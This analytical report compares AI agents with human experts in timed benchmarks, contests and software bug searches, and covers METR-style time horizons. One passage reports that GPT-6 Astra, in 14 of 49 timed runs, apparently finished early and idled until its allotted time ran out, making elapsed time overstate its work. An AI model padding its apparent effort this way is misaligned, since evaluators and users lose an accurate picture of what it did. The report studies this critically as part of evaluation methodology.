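| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness |

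Moving Opus 4.5 from a casual session into the harness cut the count by 12%, while another nine and a half hours cut it by only 6%. The harness therefore mattered more than the extra time. Hume does not give the number of tokens or parallel attempts behind each figure, so "two hours in the harness" could mean far more than two hours of work by one copy of the model.

A person still held the overall record, with a solution substantially better than anything Claude had produced, though submissions had no time limit. Hume gave no cycle count for the record, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a later model has beaten it. The comparison ends with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since. It is also unclear how much AI helped the record holder, since candidates were free to use it.

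Anthropic tested its own model on its own test and compared it with human results that only Anthropic could see. The company has an interest in showing that Claude is good at engineering, although Hume also had the opposite incentive, because a test that Claude can pass is no use for hiring. Anthropic has released the problem, so anyone can try to reproduce the models' cycle counts, but nobody outside the company can check the best human result within two hours.

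Hume tried to restore the human lead by changing the problem. The first new problem, taken from real work at Anthropic, was to rearrange data on the chip without causing memory conflicts. Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by restructuring the whole computation, which Hume had not thought of. After Hume blocked that approach, the model failed at first but solved the problem when given a longer thinking budget. Engineers on many platforms have struggled with such conflicts, and Hume thinks the model had learned from their experience.

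Hume made the next test deliberately strange, basing it on Zachtronics games, in which players write programs with a tiny and awkward set of instructions. It asked for the shortest possible solutions and provided no debugging tools, so candidates had to decide whether to build some. Opus 4.5 failed the first medium-hard puzzle, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than Hume could still outscore it. The unfamiliar problems restored a lead that people had previously kept only when they had unlimited time, but the test looks much less like the job.

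### What an hour contains

Benchmarks differ in what they count toward a model's time limit. *CheckerBench* (2026), in which agents write programs that search code for bugs, counts the time a model spends responding and running its tools, but leaves out queues and maintenance pauses. *TML-Bench* (2026), a test of making predictions from tables of data, keeps the clock running until the agent finishes. If the agent exceeds its limit of 4, 10 or 20 minutes by more than a small grace period, the run counts as a timeout even if a finished file exists. The *TML-Bench* rule suits a user who needs an answer by a deadline. The *CheckerBench* rule is better for comparing abilities, since delays from a busy server don't reflect a model's skill. Under that rule, experts should also get back the time they lose to a broken computer.

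Parallel copies are a bigger problem. METR counted 16 half-hour runs as eight hours, which is a fair measure of the total work, but a user with 16 machines would have the results in half an hour. People can work in parallel too, but 16 experts are much harder to find than 16 copies of a model, and each expert has to read the problem.

The same number of hours can also cost very different amounts. In RE-Bench, an average eight-hour agent run used $123 worth of tokens, while an expert received about $1,855. One expert's pay would therefore have covered the tokens for about 15 agent runs, though these figures leave out the GPUs both sides needed. Costs differ between models too. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to work for set periods on the same tasks. At list prices, 666 runs cost about $3,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $12,000 with GPT-6 Astra, or $4.50 and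 $18 a run.

Models get more done in an hour than people partly because they read faster. The average RE-Bench run took in 29 million tokens, though much of this was probably the same text sent again at each step. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through only 120,000 words. Models were also faster on other benchmarks. In *EpiBench* (2026), a test of multi-step research work, experts with PhDs needed 39 hours for the whole set, and the models took between 7 and 26. In the *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), models were between two and more than ten times as fast as experts. However, the models in *EpiBench* were far less successful than the experts, so their speed was of limited use.

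### Limits that are too short, and agents that stop early

An equal time limit can still turn a comparison into a test of speed. In *VeriWeb*, Shunyu Liu, Minghao Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 302 research tasks that require many linked web searches, such as finding the bank whose profit margins rose most and then its chairman. People had written the reference answers in sessions of one to two hours. For a separate comparison, five other people attempted a sample of 50 tasks with 12 minutes for each, roughly the time several of the agents needed. The five people completed none of the tasks. Averaged over the five difficulty levels, they got about 22% of the requested items right, while four "deep research" agents from Google and OpenAI got between 23% and 33%.

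These agents were better than people at web research with a 12-minute limit, but that is an unusual limit to set for a person. Liu and colleagues put human ability on these tasks close to 100% without a limit. That number is an assumption, because the people's answers are the answer key and would score 100% even where they were wrong. The annotators' sessions of one or two hours don't show how long the research takes either, because they also had to record their screens, highlight evidence and write up each step. Testing people with a limit of 30 or 60 minutes, and having separate people write the key, would give a much better estimate of how much time people need to match the agents.

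A long time limit raises a different problem, because agents often leave much of it unused. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), agents could spend three hours on each question, but 95% of runs ended within about 50 minutes and no fully correct answer took longer than 1.9 hours. If lawyers used all three hours, they would be compared with most of the models working for less than one hour. Similarly, two of the agents in the university penetration test finished long before the professionals, who worked for the full ten hours.

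One remedy is to tell the agent how long to work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tried this on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. They requested three different durations for each task and removed the benchmarks' own time limits. GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, compared with 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for Claude Fable 5.1. When the requested time for the same task increased 16-fold, Astra's working time increased about 12-fold, Sol's fivefold and Fable's less than twofold. Fable mostly worked for as long as the task required, whatever the instruction, except on open-ended tasks, where there is always more to improve.

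An agent can also run for its allotted time without working for all of it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 agentic runs that Astra had ended on time. In 11 the agent was still doing useful work near the end, in 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and put itself to sleep until the time was up. An evaluator who checked only the elapsed time would have recorded that all 49 runs used the full time budget.

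Between the shortest requested time and the longest, typically 16 times as long, the score stayed the same on nearly two-thirds of tasks, rose on about a quarter and fell on roughly one in eight. Each agent had only one run per duration, so the falls and some of the rises were presumably luck. If luck raises scores as often as it lowers them, the longer time helped on only about one task in ten.

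But on some kinds of work, agents are limited by time. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write training tasks of the right difficulty for another model. The model kimi-k3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes. An agent can find out how hard its task is for the other model only by running that model and checking the success rate, and each round of testing and adjusting takes time. Extra time helps most when the agent gets feedback on its work, such as a failed test or a faster program. It doesn't help an agent that has already answered a factual question and has no way to check the answer.

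A fair test should therefore announce the time limit to both sides, save their work at fixed points and record when each of them stops. If an agent finishes early, the organisers can restart it with an instruction to look for improvements, as long as the experts get the same encouragement. One long run is a poor substitute for separate runs with shorter limits. *CheckerBench* estimates its results for 10 to 40 minutes by counting only the runs that had finished by then, without giving the agents a shorter deadline. Both agents and experts might have chosen a quicker method if they had known they had only ten minutes.

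### Contests as ready-made comparisons

Contests solve several of these problems. The tasks are usually new, everyone starts at the same time, and the human entrants are skilled and badly want to win. The organisers also settle the scoring before they know who will benefit. But every contest format rewards particular strengths, and most organisers designed theirs only for people.

The heuristic final of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a programming contest in Japan, is the contest closest to RE-Bench. In July 2025 the finalists had ten hours for a single optimisation problem with no known perfect answer. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak came first and a model from OpenAI came second. A long contest on one problem gives people time to recover from a slow start. The open-ended score rewards an idea found in the ninth hour, but it also suits a model that can test thousands of small variations.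 In the ICPC, the leading contest for university teams, three students share one computer for five hours, and a solution either passes all the tests or earns nothing. That format favours fast and accurate coding, and sharing a keyboard slows the students but not a model.

Contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad sit two papers of 4.5 hours, each with three problems. The problem statements are a few lines long, and there are no files to explore or tools to learn, so contestants lose little time before they start solving. The maximum score is 42 points, so the contest can't measure ability beyond what is needed to solve all six problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned 35 points in 2025 within the time limit, equivalent to five complete solutions out of six. The limit applied only to time, so a company could use as much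 computing as it liked in those hours, unlike a student, who has one brain to work with.

In the AgentDS contest, human teams had far more time than the AI agents later compared with them. The contest's 17 data science problems came from six industries and included predicting hospital readmissions and detecting insurance fraud (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026, *AgentDS Technical Report*). Twenty-nine teams of up to four people had ten days in October 2025 and could use any AI tools. After the contest, three agents running Claude Opus 4.7 tried the same problems with no human help and ten minutes for each problem. They would have placed 9th, 10th and 11th.

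The contest is weak evidence for Luo and colleagues' conclusions that human expertise remains essential and that people working with AI outperform either alone. The agents had ten minutes for each of 17 problems, less than three hours in total, while the teams had ten days. With more time the agents might have ranked higher, since kimi-k3 did much better with three hours than with 45 minutes. On the other hand, the agents ran a newer model than the teams had during the contest. Every team could use AI, so the results can't show that people working with it outperform people working without it.

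The scoring also rewarded breadth. If *n* teams submit a solution to a problem, the team in place *r* scores (n + 1 − r)/n, and a team that submits nothing scores zero. The scores are averaged within each industry and then across the six industries. A team that came first on every problem in one industry and ignored the others would score 1/6, or 0.167, slightly more than the median team's 0.156. An agent that attempts all 17 problems can beat such a specialised team without coming first on any problem. The gap between the best agent (0.510) and the best team (0.860) is harder to explain by breadth.

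Hacking contests compare people with and without AI more directly. In a capture-the-flag contest, a team proves it has broken in by finding a hidden piece of text, the flag. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on the NeuroGrid contest of November 2025, in which Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to human-only teams and to teams with AI. Across the whole field, the teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. Among the top 5%, the ratio was 1.69. The best teams with AI worked three to four times faster than their human rivals, but the most any of them solved was 32 challenges, while a human-only team solved all 36.

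The winner depends on when the scores are compared. In a much shorter contest, the faster teams would probably have been ahead, and the four challenges that decided the result might not have mattered. Ranking teams by the number of challenges solved by the end favours those that can finish the hardest ones, however slowly, while giving more points for early solutions would favour the teams with AI. The result also depends on one exceptional human team, so it is weak evidence of what most human teams could do in the same time.

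Human-only groups like this are getting harder to find. Pogorelec reports that at a larger Hack The Box event in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered AI agents, compared with 16 of the next 75. The median solution arrived 13.8 hours into the contest, down from 26 hours two years earlier, and 15 teams completed every challenge, up from two. Hack The Box does not attribute these changes to AI, because the challenges, the teams and their preparation had also changed. To compare experts with agents, organisers will need separate divisions for people, agents and mixed teams, all working on the same problems at the same time.

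## How much code each side examines

A security researcher and a model can each spend 40 hours on the same program and examine very different amounts of it. The researcher might read a few dozen files while the model reads every file in the program. This difference can matter more than skill on a large program, but it disappears on a short file because both sides can read all of it.

The number of bugs that a side can expect to find is

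share of the code covered × relative density × chance of spotting each bug × total number of bugs.

Relative density is the number of bugs per line in the code the side covers, divided by the average for the whole program. It equals 1 if the bugs are evenly spread.

A hypothetical program has 300,000 lines and 100 evenly spread bugs. An expert reads 300 lines an hour and spots 60% of the bugs in the code she reads. In 40 hours she covers 12,000 lines, or 4% of the program, and finds 0.04 × 0.6 × 100 = 2.4 bugs. A model that reads the whole program once and spots only 30% of the bugs finds 30. To find 30, the expert would have to read half the program, which would take 500 hours.

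The expert does better on a single 300-line file, because she has a 60% chance of spotting any given bug in it and the model has a 30% chance. But with one bug per 3,000 lines, about nine in ten files of that length contain no bug. An evaluator who tests both sides on short files with known bugs has therefore already done most of the searching for them.

Between these extremes, the two sides tie on a program of 24,000 lines. In 40 hours the expert finds 60% of the bugs in 12,000 of those lines, and the model finds the same number of bugs by reading all 24,000 once. The expert finds more bugs in shorter programs, and the model finds more in longer ones.

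The expert would not pick her files at random, though. If she can recognise files where bugs are five times denser than average, her 12,000 lines contain 20 bugs and she finds 12. That is still far fewer than the model's 30, but the model would now have to examine 120,000 lines to match her, up from 24,000. To match the model on the full program, she would need files where bugs are 12.5 times denser than average. Few programs have 12,000 lines like that, and her advantage would shrink as she used up the best files.

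The model can make more than one pass, and three independent passes would find 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of the bugs. That beats the expert even on a 300-line file. But independence is a generous assumption. If the model finds half of the bugs 60% of the time and never finds the other half, one pass still finds 30% on average, but three passes find only 47%. No number of passes can find more than 50%, so the expert keeps her lead on short files.

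| Search of the 300,000 lines | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Expert, 40 hours, files chosen at random | 2.4 |
| Expert, 40 hours, files with five times the density | 12 |
| Model, one pass | 30 |
| Model, three passes, half the bugs invisible to it | 47 |
| Model, three independent passes | 66 |

The example also assumes that the chance of spotting a bug does not depend on how many others are nearby. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) gives evidence against this for older open models. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C files that had one, 55% in files with three, and 39% in files with nine, although the number it found per file still rose. If newer models have the same weakness, they will miss the largest share of bugs in the files that a good expert would choose.

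### When repeated passes find the same bugs

Real passes are far from independent. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns past security fixes into rules for searching other programs. Ten identical runs together produced 243 distinct findings. Three runs recovered 75.8% of them, and five recovered 85.7%.

Some findings are nearly certain to appear in any run and others are rare, so later runs mostly repeat what earlier ones found. Of the 243 findings, 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one. If every finding had the same chance of appearing in any run, that chance would have to be about 37% to produce the first of the percentages above. Almost none of the findings would then have appeared in all ten runs, and about 14 would have appeared in only one.

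Findings that appear in few scans also tend to be doubtful. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) scanned ten small JavaScript programs five times with each of five Claude configurations. When a configuration found a flaw on the reference list, it usually found it in all five scans (134 of 158 cases). Of the 161 other reports, 80 appeared in only one scan. The reference list came from a scanner sold by Snyk, which ran the study, so some of the other reports may well be flaws that the scanner missed.

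A report can be wrong even if every scan repeats it. In one program, all 25 scans reported a flaw in a function that looks like a database query but only prints text. In another, all 25 reported a flaw that was missing from Snyk's list and was probably real. Someone had to read the code to tell these cases apart.

Carlini told Security Cryptography Whatever that he ran the model five or ten times over each file of the Linux kernel that seemed relevant. In one of his projects, a model found a bug in two runs out of 20. At that rate, five passes have about a 41% chance of finding the bug and ten have about 65%, so he would have missed many bugs of this kind. He said that he did not yet have a plot of where the results level off.

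### Searching file by file

Carlini's method starts each of the model's searches from a different file. The model may follow the code into other files, so the starting files only spread the searches across the program.

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 in a similar way on Firefox, in the largest such search for which it has published detailed counts from a single program. Anthropic says the model scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files over two weeks, which led to 112 unique reports. That is fewer than Carlini's 122 crashing inputs, perhaps because some of those inputs triggered the same bug. Mozilla classed 22 of the bugs as security vulnerabilities, about one for every 270 files scanned, and rated 14 of them as high severity.

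The 22 vulnerabilities were more than Mozilla had received from all sources in any month of 2025. This rate is impressive, but it is not a comparison with experts under equal conditions, because nobody knows how many hours people spent searching Firefox in those months or which files they read.

The search also came nowhere near finding all the bugs in Firefox. Carlini guessed that running Opus 4.6 for twice as long would find only a few more. Yet The Decoder reports that Mozilla later fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with the help of Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as the earlier search found. Some of these may have been in new code. Even so, when a model stops finding bugs, it has most likely reached the limit of its own ability.

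Examining more code does not always lead to finding more bugs. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models carried out 84 searches of compiled Windows code. The number of functions a model inspected had almost no correlation with the number of bugs it found (−0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1). Two models made about 13,000 test runs each, but one caused 76 crashes and the other 431. Coverage decides the outcome in the invented example because the model reads 25 times as much code as the expert. When all contestants can read plenty of code, the chance of spotting a bug in that code probably matters more than the amount they read.

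### Scoring when nobody knows how many bugs there are

An expert who finds eight bugs might have found nearly all the bugs in the program or hardly any. Evaluators can estimate the total by planting bugs in the code. If a reviewer finds 30 of 50 planted bugs and 24 real ones, her chance of spotting a bug is about 60%, and the program probably contains about 24 / 0.6 = 40 real ones. This works only if the planted bugs are as hard to find as the real ones. Planted bugs also make the code unusually dense with errors, which *Beyond Single Bugs* suggests could lower a model's score.

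Historical bugs are more realistic. The evaluator has each side search an old version of a program, then checks which of the bugs that developers later fixed it found. Anthropic did this for its December 2026 study of logic bugs, which break a program's own rules without necessarily crashing it. The study used 21 bugs from four widely used programs, all disclosed between 2016 and 2026. An input counted as triggering a bug if it made the old and fixed versions of the program give different results.

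*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the researchers compared four methods of finding 21 bugs with Claude Mythos 5. When the model had only the source code, it found 11 bugs by reviewing the code as an agent and eight by writing informal proofs that the code was correct. It found none by guiding a fuzzer, a program that tests software on huge numbers of generated inputs, and none by symbolic execution, which works out mathematically which inputs reach each part of a program. When the researchers also told the model which rule the code was supposed to follow, it found 20 bugs by code review and all 21 by informal proofs.

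Most of the misses therefore came from not knowing what the program was meant to do. This study had no human participants. It counted a bug as found if any of three runs triggered it, and each run could submit up to 1,000 inputs. A fair comparison with experts should give both sides the same documentation and the same number of runs and inputs.

Old bugs may be in a model's training data. Newer models did much better in this test (Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug by code review, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15), but they have also had more opportunity to learn about the bugs. Anthropic's researchers partly checked for this by asking each model about the bugs without showing it the code. Historical bugs have also all been found by somebody already, so the test can't measure whether one side is better at finding the kind that everyone else has overlooked.

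The alternative is to search current code and count the reports that turn out to be right. The winner can then depend on the counting rules, as it did in *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026). Groß, of Google's Project Zero security team, compared two Google tools that search for bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, by counting their reports from April to September 2026. BigSleep is an AI agent that reviews new code once a day, and Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that runs continuously on many machines.

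| What to count | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates or intended behaviour | 45 | 37 |

The lead changes twice across the three rows. Many of BigSleep's reports concerned configuration problems with little effect on security, and Fuzzilli's reports included many duplicates that the tracking system had not recognised. The last row is the fairest comparison, and Groß calls it roughly a tie. It leaves out cost, because Google has not tuned either tool to find bugs cheaply. Both tools examined new code in the same program, so scope was fairly equal, but the comparison did not include a human reviewer.

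Earlier searches also affect the count. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the lead developer of curl, a program for transferring data, describes a scan of its 178,000 lines that found one low-severity vulnerability. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. The developer concluded that Mythos was at most slightly better than those tools, but acknowledged that they had found the easier bugs first. An expert and a model must therefore start from the same version of the code, and neither should benefit from the other's fixes.

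For some properties, a proof can replace the count. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A valid proof shows that no violation of the property remains, so an evaluator would know that the two sides together had missed no bugs of that kind, though they could still have missed other kinds.

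### Estimating the bugs that both sides missed

When two reviewers search the same code for defects, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of the total number of defects. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second. Software inspectors have used it since Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's list of defects as a catch, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026).

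Suppose an expert finds 40 bugs and a model finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The expert found 12 of the model's 30, or 40%. If that is also her success rate for the program as a whole, her 40 bugs are 40% of the total, which must be about 100:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of shared bugs. Chapman's version of the estimate, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives (41 × 31 / 13) − 1, or about 97 bugs in total. Together the two sides found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different bugs, so about 40 remain.

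The method assumes that one side is no more likely to find a bug if the other side has found it. In practice, some bugs are easy for everyone to find. If a program has 200 bugs, and each side finds 60% of the 50 easy ones and 5% of the 150 hard ones, each list has about 37.5 bugs and about 18.4 are on both. The estimate is then 77, well under half the true number. In the worst case, there are bugs that neither side can find. The lists of 40 and 30 would be the same if the program contained another 300 of these.

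The estimate can also be too high. If the expert is good at logic bugs and the model at memory errors, they will find few of the same bugs, which inflates the estimate. False alarms inflate it too. Ten false reports would lengthen the expert's list from 40 to 50 and raise the estimate from 100 to 125, since the model is unlikely to make the same ten mistakes. Evaluators should confirm the reports first, then treat the estimate as a guide to whether many bugs remain.

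The overlap can be hard to measure. Groß found that 25% of the specific bugs reported by BigSleep and Fuzzilli in those six months overlapped, but thinks this figure is probably too low. One reason may be that a tool can no longer find a bug once the other has reported it and an engineer has fixed it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60%. If both percentages are shares of all the distinct bugs found, applying them to the counts of 45 and 37 gives estimated totals of about 100 and about 54, so the estimate depends heavily on how the overlap is measured. In both cases, though, each tool could find many bugs that the other could not.

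Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the security company Echo found much less overlap between models. Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three software projects. Removing duplicates and false positives reduced their 446 findings to 121 possible issues. Only one of these was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and 100 were found by just one.

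There are reasons to be cautious about Echo's finding that no single model is enough. The finding suits Echo's business, which is selling products for securing software. The company has not named the projects, so outsiders cannot check the issues. It reported automated attack tests for only the 55 issues that the models had rated high or critical, and confirmed 31 of those at high severity. Any mistakes that remain among the 121 issues would make the models look more different than they are, because different models seldom make the same mistake.

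Mitchell's account also does not say how much two runs of the same model overlap, which is the natural yardstick for disagreement between models. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), between 35% and 83% of the confirmed bugs from two identical runs appeared in both. Some of the disagreement between Echo's models is probably this ordinary variation between runs. Studies that compare an expert's list of bugs with a model's should run the model at least twice, and ideally have a second expert search the code.

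### False alarms and the cost of checking

A list of bugs is useful only after someone has checked it. Suppose a model produces 100 reports, and an expert who charges $90 an hour takes two hours to check each one. Checking them all costs $18,000, which is $200 per real bug if 90 reports are right and $600 if 30 are. The model's search may cost much less than the checking, so a comparison that counts only the model's fees can make the model look several times cheaper than it is.

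The curl scan is a small-scale example. Its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected the other three because the behaviour was documented. The report also described about 20 bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and the lead developer found barely any false positives overall. The model was better at finding faults than at judging whether they threatened security.

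At a larger scale, people cannot keep up with checking what the models flag. Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them by late May 2026 and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. But those 1,900 were probably not a random sample. If Anthropic sent the most convincing reports first, the rate among the other 21,119 could be much lower. Checking 400 randomly chosen reports would be enough to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points.

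Severity ratings also need checking. Reviewers examined 1,752 of the findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and CyberScoop reports that over 90% were real but that the reviewers agreed with the rating for only about 62%. In Echo's study, the models rated 45% of the issues as high or critical, and 26% kept that rating after testing. A score that gives more points for serious bugs should use reviewers' ratings for both the expert's findings and the model's.

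*What an LLM Can Find* (Paganini, 2026) gives a more complete account of the costs. It describes a review of GlobaLeaks, a whistleblowing platform whose software professionals had audited six times in 13 years. A search with several language models then found 29 confirmed vulnerabilities, 12 ways to make the service unavailable, and 42 possible improvements, for about $3,140 in model fees. The published record also includes 27 findings that the reviewers rejected, for a total of 110.

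The quoted cost of $77 per confirmed finding is the fees divided by 41, a count that includes 12 availability problems as well as the 29 vulnerabilities. Dividing by the vulnerabilities alone gives $108. Neither figure includes the time reviewers spent tracing every candidate through the code. If each of the 110 findings took two hours to check at $90 an hour, the checking cost $19,800, more than six times the fees. The true figure could be higher because the reviewers had to pick these findings out of a much larger number of candidates.

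The six teams of auditors worked on earlier versions of the code, with their own budgets and instructions, so the review doesn't show that the models outperformed them. The developers had made 183 changes in the month before the search, and some of the 29 vulnerabilities may not have existed during any audit. The review is still good evidence that audited software can contain many bugs that models find cheaply. To compare the models with auditors, GlobaLeaks would need to give a new team of auditors the same version of the code.

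### Studies with people on the other side

Few studies have made that kind of comparison. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, found that only 12% of the assessments it covered compared an agent with people. Of the bug-finding studies in this report, only the university penetration test gave people and agents the same target and roughly the same time.

| Study | What the model's results can be compared with | People under matched conditions? |
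|---|---|---|
| Firefox search | Monthly reports from all sources | No |
| BigSleep and Fuzzilli | A fuzzer | No |
| Anthropic's logic bugs | Other methods and other models | No |
| GlobaLeaks review | Six earlier audits | No |
| Echo's study | Two other models | No |
| University penetration test | Ten professionals | Roughly |

The target in that study was a network, so scope is the number of machines instead of lines of code. With about 8,000 machines to examine in ten hours, the ten professionals mostly searched different parts of the network. They found 49 different vulnerabilities between them, but nobody found more than 13. Lin and colleagues report that two of the vulnerabilities were on most people's lists, while most of the others were on only one or two. One tester noted a vulnerable server but never went back to it, though others reported it. ARTEMIS could follow up several promising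 machines at once by running up to eight sub-agents in parallel.

Each side's tools also kept it from properly examining some machines within its official scope. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a remote-control page, but ARTEMIS had trouble operating the page's graphical interface. On an older server whose encryption modern browsers reject, the professionals gave up when the page would not load, and all of them missed a flaw that both versions of ARTEMIS found.

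A much smaller share of the professionals' reports were false alarms. Lin and colleagues' percentages imply that 69 of the professionals' 71 reports were valid, compared with nine of 11 for the stronger version of ARTEMIS and six of 11 for the version that used only GPT-5. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, when the server had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed. Newer models may do better. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that tested Mythos Preview on its own systems, says the model had a lower rate of false positives than human testers, according to The Decoder. But that is one company's report, and the people may not have searched the same code.

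The university study did not deduct points for false reports. For severity, it awarded eight points for a critical vulnerability, five for a high one, three for a medium one, two for a low one and one for an informative finding. Testers earned fewer points for technical difficulty if they verified a flaw but did not exploit it. If the study had deducted five points for each false report, the stronger version of ARTEMIS would have fallen from second place to fourth and the GPT-5 version from seventh to tenth. The right penalty may be higher or lower than five points, and an organisation could set its own from records of how long its staff take to reject a false report.

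A smaller scope did not always help the agent. When Lin and colleagues told ARTEMIS only which machine to examine, it found within two hours at most one of the four flaws it had missed earlier. It often reported minor problems and moved on. Hints about the kind of flaw helped more, much as knowing the rule helped Mythos 5.

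## Using human working time to measure task difficulty

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, so it can compare jobs as different as breaking into a network and speeding up a GPU program. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. This measure lets METR compare models that are too far apart in ability for any ordinary test, such as one that can only pick the right file name from a list and one that can write a whole program.

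### From working times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six tasks, such as choosing the shell script from four file names, take a person 30 seconds or less. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The remaining seven are the RE-Bench research tasks.

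Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of these tasks. A task's human time *t* is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, *t* is two hours. The RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as either a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, the pass mark represents human performance. In RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

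Agents succeed less often as *t* rises. Kwa and colleagues describe the decline with a logistic curve, fitted separately for each agent:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here *p* is the agent's predicted chance of success, *h* is its 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply its chances fall each time the task's length doubles. Both *h* and β are fitted to the agent's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the agent has an even chance of success on a task of length *h*.

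The 80% horizon follows from the same curve. σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is ln 4, or 1.386. Setting β(log₂ h − log₂ t) to 1.386 and solving for *t* gives

t = h × 2^(−1.386/β).

With β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, h. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.54 and 0.69.

Two agents with the same horizon can still differ a good deal. Both agents in this invented example have a horizon of two hours:

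| Human time for the task | Agent A, β = 0.6 | Agent B, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 97% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 8% |

The 80% horizon is 24 minutes for agent A and 54 minutes for agent B. B is better for short tasks that must be done dependably, but A is better for eight-hour tasks with an oracle, where one success in four or five attempts may be enough.

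The curve is less reliable far from its middle. With β = 0.6, the formula puts any model's 99% horizon at about 1/200 of its 50% horizon, or about 36 seconds for a model with a 50% horizon of two hours. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

The logistic curve is also a convenience, not a theory of why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares it with exponential decay, which assumes an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute's worth of human work, on mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude, but their predictions can differ for long tasks. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, exponential decay predicts 6% success on eight-hour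 tasks, while the logistic curve with β = 0.6 predicts 23%.

### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours in a model's two-hour horizon are a person's working time, used to measure a task's difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains in its FAQ that they don't measure how long the model can work unattended, which is how people often read them. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon without doing anything difficult, as GPT-6 Astra did when it put itself to sleep until its requested time was up.

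A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success on two-hour tasks on average, but its chances on individual tasks can vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. An agent's runs on a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the agent and the task's length.

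Extra attempts therefore help less than the horizon suggests, as in a bug search where the model never finds some of the bugs. A model that succeeds on half of two-hour tasks in one attempt would solve 87.5% of them in three attempts if it had a 50% chance on each task. It would solve only 62.5% if it always succeeded on a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had a 50% chance on the rest.

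A task's length, in METR's sense, also differs from the total work it involves. METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work. It treats searching for a needle in a ten-million-word haystack the same way. A long task is one that people can't split up so easily, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem. By this definition, much of Carlini's search of the Linux kernel was a large number of short tasks. The measure therefore doesn't capture a model's advantage in covering more code than an expert can read.

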